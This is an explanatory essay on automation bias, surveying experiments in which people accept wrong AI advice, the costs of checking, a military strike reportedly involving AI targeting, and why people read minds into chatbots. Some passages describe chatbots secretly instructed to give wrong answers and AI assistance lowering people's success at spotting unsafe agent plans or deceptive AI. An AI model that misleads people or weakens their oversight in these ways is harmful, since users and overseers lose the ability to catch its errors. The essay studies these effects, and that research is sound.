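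The 7% could be too high as a measure of the AI's influence, because experts vary widely on this task and some would probably have crossed the threshold on a second look without any advice. No group made both estimates unaided, so the experiment can't show how many would have. But the figure is low as a measure of how vulnerable experts are to wrong advice, because its denominator includes all the cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

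Two other experiments show how much the denominator matters. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked people to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, gave them advice and let them change their answers. They compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested people on matching faces and, in one condition, showed them the AI's answer only when it contradicted their own.

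| Experiment | What the percentage is a share of | Correct answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | All estimates made with AI advice | 7% |
| Kahn and colleagues | All easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% of the public's, 3.9% of the cadets' |
| Kahn and colleagues, statistical model | Easier trials with wrong AI advice | 18.2% for the public, 8.3% for the cadets |
| *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* | Cases where wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer | 16% |

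In all of these experiments, people usually kept a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. In the face-matching experiment, they showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 59% of the time.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

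These drops of 60 and 37 percentage points compare images that had right suggestions with images that had wrong ones, so they combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. They also include images that the radiologists would have misread anyway. For both reasons, they are not rates of reversal. The AI's high error rate straight after a perfect run was also unusual and may have caught the radiologists off guard.

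But people who have already committed to an answer may defend it rather than switch to the AI's. In the face-matching experiment, people followed the AI less when they answered first and the AI then contradicted them. Many products show the AI's answer from the start, and the user never forms a separate one. Counting reversals gives clearer evidence that the AI changed a judgment, but it probably understates how often this happens in everyday use.

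Automation bias also depends on who takes part in the study. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four without such evidence all used experts on work that fitted their jobs, and in the other studies, experts doing familiar tasks also showed much weaker effects. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. That can't be the whole explanation, since Dratsch's radiologists were doing a familiar kind of work and still followed many wrong suggestions.

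### How strongly an answer anchors judgment

Counting reversals misses smaller shifts. If a pathologist's estimate moves from 60% to 50% because of a wrong prediction, it stays on the same side of the threshold, but the AI has still influenced it. Researchers measure such shifts with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Someone who first estimates 20%, sees an AI prediction of 60% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

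Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 560 assisted estimates. The experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's predictions 0.44. Suppose the true share of tumour cells and the expert's first estimate are both 20%, and the AI predicts 40%. Leaving aside the model's constant term, the final estimate would be 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or about 29%. This would put the expert on the wrong side of a 25% threshold, even though they gave more weight to their own judgment than to the AI's.

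Giving an AI's estimate a weight near one half can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates makes sense if they are equally good. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice from others. The experts would show a bias only if they gave the AI more weight than its accuracy justified. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts gave less weight to poor predictions than to good ones but did not ignore them, as one would expect if they could partly recognise bad predictions. This is weaker evidence of irrationality than the classic anchoring experiments, in which an obviously irrelevant number shifts people's estimates.

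The experts' confidence is more worrying. On average, they rated it 3.30 out of 5 without the AI and 3.64 with it, and they relied on the AI more when they felt more confident. Agreeing with an AI can feel like getting a second opinion, even when the AI has already influenced the person's own judgment.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Many of these systems gave a label or a number. A chatbot can also supply the reasoning for a diagnosis, and a doctor may use its answer to decide what to look for next. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of such advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

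In the summer of 2025, physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, with optional advice from ChatGPT alongside the usual references. The researchers randomly gave half the physicians access to error-free advice. For the other half, they planted clinically significant errors in the advice on three of the six patients. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

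The group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the group whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

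The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. It also can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone, because no group worked without ChatGPT. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians.

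Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a more basic objection, that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so a mistaken colleague or a faulty laboratory result might have lowered the scores just as much. Qazi and colleagues compared right and wrong advice, all of it from ChatGPT. They showed that the errors did harm, but not that physicians deferred because the advice came from a machine. To test that, an experiment has to keep the error the same and change only its apparent source.

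### The same mistake from a colleague

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark a student's exercise. Each teacher saw the exercise, a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teacher could work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the proposed mark too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

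| Proposed mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark teachers were shown was too harsh, labelling it as an AI's rather than a colleague's made the marks they gave less fair. The difference was 0.30 points after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, or 22% of the distance under the colleague's label. When the mark they were shown was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

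The objection is largely right about this experiment, but not completely. When a harsh mark came from a colleague, teachers' grades were 1.38 points from the fair mark, and labeling the harsh mark as AI-generated added 0.30 points. The proposed mark may not explain all of the 1.38 points, because no group graded without one and some teachers may be strict by habit. But the wrong information alone can't explain the extra 0.30 points, since both groups had the same information.

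The experiment also complicates Skitka's conclusion that people follow wrong advice because they don't look at the evidence. The AI label made a difference even though the teachers had the list of correct and incorrect answers in front of them. Some teachers may have skimmed the list once they saw that an AI had produced the mark, and others may have read it and trusted the mark anyway, but the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

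Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the effect on harsh marks. But they collected those ratings after the grading and call the analysis suggestive. Teachers also rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when its mark was harsh. That fits the explanation poorly, although the gap was smaller than for lenient marks. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, more educated and more confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

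In other settings, the AI label had no effect or the opposite effect. Kahn and colleagues also varied whether advice came from an AI or a human analyst. Members of the public changed their answers in 12.1% of cases after AI advice and 11.1% after human advice. Cadets did so in 6.5% and 6.1% of cases. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both groups also rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong AI advice. The researchers count this as algorithm aversion, though some people may have been confident in their first answer.

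Physicians in one study gave more weight to a familiar test than to AI. In Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), *AI adoption by human experts*, 372 Danish primary care physicians judged whether patients described on paper had a urinary tract infection. They then received new evidence, labelled either as an AI prediction or as the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. Both were equally accurate, but the physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it.

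Given these results, the least certain part of the usual account of automation bias is the idea that people give an answer more weight because it comes from an AI. An AI label can have this effect, but it depends on what people compare the AI with and on the kind of mistake. There is much stronger evidence that a wrong answer sways people regardless of its source. This is still a serious problem for hospitals, because a widely used system can give the same wrong answer to thousands of doctors, far more people than a mistaken colleague would mislead.

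### When help leaves average accuracy unchanged

A test of average accuracy can completely miss the harm done when people accept wrong answers from AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked for facts, and others asked whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether an AI was being deceptive. The human answer to each question was the most common answer among three workers. Without help, the human answer was right on 62.5% of the questions, and an AI model called Sonnet was right on 65.3%.

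In one form of help, Sonnet supplied up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. With this help, people were right on 61.7% of the questions, so it seemed to make almost no difference. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on the rest it rose by 7.3 percentage points. For every 1,000 questions, these percentages give the following numbers of correct human answers:

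| | Questions | Right without help | Right with help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet was right | 653 | 498 | 546 | +48 |
| Sonnet was wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 | −56 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 625 | 617 | −8 |

The gains and losses almost cancel in number, but the losses matter more. On the 653 questions that Sonnet got right, its owner could have used its answer without human help. On the other 347, only a person could supply the right answer, and people with help did so 56 fewer times. Someone who always picked the right answer when either the person or Sonnet had it would score 78.0% with unaided people, but only about 72.4% with people who had help.

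In the other form of help, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. This raised overall human accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would adopt this system as an improvement. On detailed unsafe plans for an AI agent, where the purpose is to spot the danger, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first form of help and to 84.9% with the second.

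Simple anchoring on the first answer shown doesn't explain these results well. In the first form of help, the possible answers appeared in random order, and people could not see which one Sonnet ranked highest. When its highest-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of those who picked from the list chose the right answer on a set of questions about deception, and 16% did on a set about emotional intelligence. Picking at random from a list of three would have been right about a third of the time. The wrong answer that Sonnet ranked highest may also have been the one people found most convincing.

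Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational and do not claim that the help caused the changes. They also sorted the questions by the answers Sonnet and Gemini gave on their own, which were not always the advice people saw. On two sets of questions, for example, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping. Still, both forms of help show the same pattern, and the losses are large on questions the models got wrong.

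*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about intensive care patients, with and without AI predictions. When the predictions were most accurate, participants were 53% to 67% better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases. When the predictions were most misleading, participants were 96% to 120% worse, although unaided nurses had found some of these cases easy. A 100% decline means they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger one means they tended to mistake each for the other.

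### When deferring is the best policy

Deferring to an AI can be reasonable even when it is sometimes wrong. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a person does so 75% of the time. If the person can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, they will be most accurate if they always accept them. They will be right in 90 cases out of 100 but catch none of the ten errors.

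Accepting an AI's answer can be the better choice even when a person disagrees with it. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 75%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the person is as likely to be right when the AI is wrong as when it is right. In 100 cases, they will disagree 30 times on average, with the AI right in 22.5 of those cases and the person in 7.5. Disagreement therefore raises the chance that the AI is wrong from 10% to only 25%.

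| What the person does | Final answers right, out of 100 | AI errors caught, out of 10 | Right AI answers overturned, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Always insists on their own answer | 75 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Sends every disagreement to a perfect third check | 97.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The person in the last row is no better at the task than the person in the second row, and is right less often than someone who always defers. But their judgment adds information, because it narrows the search for errors from 100 cases to 30. A person can therefore become more accurate by always deferring to the AI, but their answers then add no information about where it is wrong.

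The best policy also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the AI is three times as likely to be right as wrong when it and a person disagree, and there is no other way to check the answer. The person should still override the AI if missing one of its errors would do more than three times as much harm as overturning a right answer. For example, a nurse who wrongly accepts a "low risk" label may lose a patient, while calling a doctor unnecessarily wastes some of the doctor's time. Overriding the label could then be the better policy, even if deferring to it would be right more often.

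It is generous to assume that people and the AI make independent errors. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, people working without help answered about 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right correctly, but only 36.7% of those it got wrong, so people and the AI often failed on the same questions. Assuming a perfect third check is also generous. Shi and colleagues tested many automatic methods of choosing between the human answer and the AI's, and across 260 combinations, the best method for each scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone.

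Whether deference is a mistake depends on what the person could have known. The students in the flight task had gauges that were always right and could be checked at a glance, so following a wrong instruction was an error by almost any standard. The Greek teachers could work out the fair mark from the list. The members of the public who identified aircraft were less able to judge the advice they received. They had been right in only 52% of their practice trials, close to chance, compared with 77% for the cadets. Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, so the public's deference may not have been a calculated choice. But it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to accept advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively, even though that person cannot be relied on to catch its errors.

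## The need to act fast: deadlines, ready answers and commitment

Someone who could catch an AI's error still has to decide whether looking for it is worth the time. Let a be the AI's accuracy, d the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of checking. A check pays if

(1 − a) × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose an AI prepares price quotes for customers and gets 98% of them right, a check finds half of the errors, and an undetected error costs $1,000. One check in a hundred then saves $1,000, so each check is worth up to $10, or fifteen minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour.

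A deadline raises c, the cost of a check. If the fifteen minutes a check takes would make the employee miss a delivery and pay a $50 penalty, the check costs $60 in total, and skipping it is the right decision. A deadline can also lower d, because a hurried check finds fewer errors. Neither effect is a bias, because the time really is short. People are biased when they systematically misjudge one of the quantities. An employee who believes that a 98% accurate AI is 99.5% accurate will value a check at $2.50 and skip a $5 check that is really worth $10. This seemingly small mistake about accuracy underestimates the error rate by a factor of four.

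| Situation | a | d | L | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 98% | 50% | $1,000 | $10 |
| The check is hurried | 98% | 20% | $1,000 | $4 |
| The employee overestimates the AI | 99.5% | 50% | $1,000 | $2.50 |
| Both | 99.5% | 20% | $1,000 | $1 |
| An error would cost $1 million | 98% | 50% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

This simplified rule assumes that a check never overturns a right answer. To apply it, users also need to know how accurate the AI is on the kind of case at hand, and they seldom do. Who bears the loss also matters. Incentives, rather than poor judgment, may lead an employee who will never hear about the error to act as if L were close to zero.

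### Cognitive surrender

People may also accept an answer without considering whether to check it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it cognitive surrender when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treats it as their own. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the result.

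Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used seven puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot inside the survey as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious but wrong answer to the others, each time with a short explanation.

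| Share of puzzles answered correctly | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 42% | 77% | 27% |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 64% | 85% | 41% |

For the second and third experiments, the last two columns cover only people who used the chatbot at least twice, and the first column comes from one puzzle that each participant solved alone.

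In the first experiment, participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to come up with on their own. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure, although it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot.

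The time limit in the second experiment made people less accurate but did not make them rely more on the chatbot. It lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on the puzzle people solved alone, and by 8 or 9 points among chatbot users, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. With or without the limit, chatbot users' accuracy was about 60 points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. People in a hurry consulted the chatbot on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% without a limit, and followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75%.

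Haste made it harder for people to correct the chatbot's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave pooled the three experiments and looked at puzzles on which people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Under the time limit, the share of these puzzles on which people rejected the chatbot's answer and found the right one fell by about 12 points, to 6%. The share on which they rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 14%. Some of them may have run out of time, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. When the chatbot was right, it protected people from the effect of the deadline. Hurried users then scored 71%, compared with 33% for hurried people working alone.

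In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, while the other participants rejected 20%. But frequent users given a wrong answer were still correct only 41% of the time, compared with 64% for participants working alone.

Shaw and Nave remark that surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Their data support this. Although the chatbot in the first experiment was wrong about half the time, people averaged 51% across the two AI columns, slightly better than the 46% they achieved without it. Participants also had no reason to suspect that someone had rigged the chatbot. The experiments also don't show whether a person who gave the chatbot's wrong answer copied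 it without thinking or read the explanation and found it convincing.

The participants' confidence is harder to defend. People without the chatbot rated their confidence at 65 out of 100 on average, already well above their accuracy. With the chatbot, accuracy rose by about 5 points and confidence by 12.

### Ten seconds per image

The pathology experiment described in the previous section also tested experts under time pressure. For half of the images, they had a ten-second countdown to estimate the share of tumour cells, both with and without the AI. The experts abandoned correct judgments in 19 of 280 assisted estimates with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it, although Rosbach and colleagues had expected the countdown to make this more common. The resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the true share compared with 19 without it. This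 difference is weak evidence, because each average is based on only 19 estimates that varied widely.

A statistical model that used all the assisted estimates gives a clearer result. Under the countdown, the weight of the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as stronger anchoring. But the shift is too small to explain why the errors grew from 19 points to 28. If the AI's prediction is 40 points above the expert's own estimate, the extra weight moves the final answer by only about 3 points.

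Giving the AI more weight may also have been sensible. When people's own estimates become less reliable and the AI's do not, they should rely more on the AI. When the experts worked without the AI, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 points to 15.3. With the AI's help, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

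Other findings on time pressure conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people depended more on automation when time was short, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they depended on it less. The conflict arises partly because studies measure different things. The results of the pathology experiment, for example, suggest that time pressure has no effect on reliance if one counts reversals, but increases it if one measures how far estimates move.

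The effort needed to get the advice probably matters too. When an AI's answer is already on the screen, as it was for the pathologists, accepting it is the fastest option. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat, ask and read the reply within the same 30 seconds. An expert who can judge a case at a glance may also find it quicker to ignore the AI. Finally, experimenters usually create pressure with a countdown for each decision, whereas pathologists hurry because they have too many cases to check, which lets them choose which ones to rush.

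### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A ready answer can end deliberation even without a deadline. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say "I don't know". Some could see an AI model's advice, which was nearly always wrong. In some conditions, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing.

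| Share of questions people declined to answer | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1a | 36% | 6% |
| Experiment 1b | 44% | 3% |
| Experiment 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| Experiment 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| Experiment 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Experiment 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Experiment 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Experiment 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

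In every experiment before the fourth, people had to ask for the advice. In experiment 4 it appeared automatically, and the result was almost the same.

With no money at stake, people gave correct answers to 27.5% of the questions without AI and to 9.2% with it. So the advice displaced answers that people would have got right, as well as turning "I don't know" into wrong guesses. Average confidence, which the researchers measured in experiment 2, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

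Financial incentives made people more careful. In experiment 3 they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16%. They still answered far too often, since under that payment scheme answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. Judging from the averages, people lost about 6 cents per question with AI and about half a cent without it.

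Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, to rule out the possibility that people stopped saying "I don't know" because they had a reliable source. Their accuracy figures therefore do not estimate how AI affects accuracy in general. They also tried three stronger models, which all failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. No one has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

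The design also provides weaker evidence that people were being unreasonable than the researchers suggest. They argue that the result cannot reflect sensible delegation because the advice was bad, but participants did not know that, and many will have had good experiences with chatbots on other questions. As in the trial of ChatGPT's advice to physicians, no group received the same wrong answers from another source, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

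### Commitment under competition

AI developers also face deadlines, many of them due to competition. A company that wants to release a model before its rivals has to decide repeatedly whether a problem is serious enough to stop for. Psychologists and management researchers have studied several biases that could distort such decisions, though mostly in fields other than AI.

Escalation of commitment means persisting with a failing project because one has already invested in it. Suppose a company has spent $90 million on a model when tests reveal a serious flaw, and finishing it would cost another $10 million. If the finished model would be worth only $6 million, the company should stop, but managers who do not want to waste the $90 million may continue. If it would be worth $30 million, they should finish it, even though the project as a whole will lose money. Continuing is therefore not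 proof of bias. Work by Keil and colleagues (2000) suggests that software projects are particularly prone to escalation.

The illusion of control occurs when people expect a better chance of personal success than the real odds justify. Ellen Langer described it in 1975 using lotteries and other games of chance. A 1996 analysis by Presson and Benassi covered 53 experiments on it. Developers who can retrain a model, restrict it or switch it off might overestimate how well they could contain a dangerous one. But unlike lottery players, they do have some control, so the lottery results don't establish whether they overestimate it, or by how much.

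People tend to keep whichever option applies if they do nothing, a tendency known as the default effect. If a launch goes ahead on the planned date unless someone objects, a worried engineer has to win the argument before then. If the launch needs fresh approval after the safety tests, the people who want it have to make the case. The same evidence could therefore lead to different decisions. Much of the support for default effects comes from choices such as enrolment in pension plans, where one person makes a routine decision alone. A launch involves many people with strong views, who may be less inclined to let the default stand.

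Competition can produce the same behaviour without any bias. Suppose a week of extra testing costs a company $5 million in lost business and has a 1% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cost the company $100 million and the public $10 billion. The company will skip the testing because its own expected benefit is only $1 million, although the expected benefit to the company and the public together is about $101 million. Training the managers to reason better would not change their decision, because they have reasoned correctly about the company's interests. Liability for the public's losses or a rule that made rivals do the same tests could change it.

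### The school in Minab

War creates stronger pressure to act fast than a product launch does. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other counts go as high as 175. The school stood on the same block as Revolutionary Guards navy buildings, on land that had once been part of their base. A visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016.

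The US military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield, and generated courses of action for strikes. With its help, the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention, since many teams can work in parallel and prepare targets in advance.

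Why the school was on the target list is much less certain. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, but as of 26 November the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months and would not be released until after the November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Accounts of the cause therefore rely largely on unnamed officials.

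Three sources told CNN that the military had received repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence before the strike on a school in Minab, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their claim that it disregarded them. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan (2026) summarised that review under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which mentions only one of the four alleged causes. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The accounts conflict less than the headlines do, because relying too much on AI is a human mistake.

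In March, US Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role in the strike, citing the pending investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Maven reportedly also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Futurism relays a New York Times report that Claude helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers, whereas heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that Claude had apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target.

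The checking rule helps to separate two explanations that press reports often merge. L was enormous because so many lives were at stake, so a check was worth a great deal of time even if an error was very unlikely. But d depends on what the reviewer looks at. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. A reviewer would have been hardly more likely to find the mistake by studying the same old record for an hour than for a minute. More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to consult another source.

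Speed may still have mattered, because a military in a hurry has less time to order that comparison or act on a warning. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target. But haste can cause such disasters without AI. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

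Automation bias would require that a reviewer in the Minab case had evidence of a school and trusted Maven instead, and nothing published so far shows this. Complacency is possible too, but proving it would require records of how often reviewers checked Maven's targets. The Pentagon's findings could help settle the matter if they show who last verified the site, what information the reviewers had and how long they had to decide.

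## The search for meaning: reading minds, reasons and competence into fluent text

Extra time helps people check an AI system only if they know what to look for, and few can see how it produces its answers. Most people see only the text, so they judge the system by features that would be good evidence about a human writer. Four such inferences affect how people judge AI.

| What people see | What they conclude | Why this usually works with people |
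|---|---|---|
| The system holds a conversation | It has a mind | For most of history, only people could converse |
| The answer is long and fluent | The answer is right | People who know little hesitate and run out of things to write |
| The system gives its reasons | They understand how it reached the answer | People's reasons often reflect how they decided |
| The system agrees with them | It gives good answers | Agreement from an independent thinker is evidence |

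### From conversation to a mind

People read human thoughts and feelings into many things besides machines, a habit called anthropomorphism. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* lists three influences on it: how easily knowledge about people comes to mind, the desire to understand and control something uncertain, and social motivation. All three can apply to chatbot users, who know how people talk, can't predict what the program will do next, and may want company.

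Even a very simple program can lead people to see understanding in text. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which picked out key words in a typed sentence and turned it into a question, as a psychotherapist might. ELIZA did not know what the words meant, but its users readily credited it with understanding. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, recounts that Weizenbaum later called this "powerful delusional thinking". Researchers now call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

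Current chatbots offer many more cues. Remarks such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and autobiographical references all make a chatbot seem more conscious, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which signs of self-reflection and emotion affected people's ratings more than how much the chatbot appeared to know. The same cue could raise one person's rating and lower another's. Technical knowledge does not reliably prevent people from seeing a chatbot as conscious. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, its internal conversational system, was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness.

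Estimates of how many people see a mind in AI depend heavily on the question asked. In a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, 67% of 300 participants attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, according to TrendWatching's *Study finds majority of people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT*. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes this result as a willingness to attribute some possibility of consciousness, and adds that people attribute far less sentience to AI than to living things. The result doesn't support Colombatto's stronger conclusion, in the University of Waterloo's *Is AI Conscious?*, that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality".

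*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 825 US adults in May 2024 how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience, meaning that they could perceive or feel. The median answer was 5%, compared with 1% among 582 AI researchers. These figures are compatible with the 67%, because people may think something is possible but very unlikely.

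More recent surveys also differ. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed thousands of people in more than 70 countries and found that 36.3% had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. This figure includes passing impressions, and people can feel understood by an AI without thinking it is conscious. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) asked US adults what they believed. In November 2026, 17% thought that some current AIs were sentient, compared with 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. More people saw feelings and emotions in AI in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the figures had returned to their earlier level.

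This fall is hard to reconcile with the expectation, which Peters shares, that more humanlike chatbots will lead more people to see them as conscious. Colombatto and Fleming found that people more familiar with ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to it, though people inclined to see a mind in a chatbot may also use it more, and others may learn from long use that fluent conversation doesn't require feelings. How participants are recruited also affects the results. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found that people recruited through Prolific, a platform that supplies participants for many AI experiments, answered quite differently from a nationally representative sample.

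Survey answers may also fail to reflect beliefs. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lead someone to call a chatbot conscious. A company may imply that its chatbot is conscious to attract customers. The makers of the companion chatbot Replika advertise an "empathetic friend" but say on a help page that Replika is not sentient. A survey respondent may give the answer that seems expected. A user may imagine that the chatbot is conscious, as people do with cartoon characters, or may decide to treat it as conscious just in case. Others actually believe it is conscious, a few so firmly that no evidence could change their minds. Conversely, someone who sincerely denies that chatbots are conscious may feel guilty after insulting one.

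### Whether seeing a mind is a mistake

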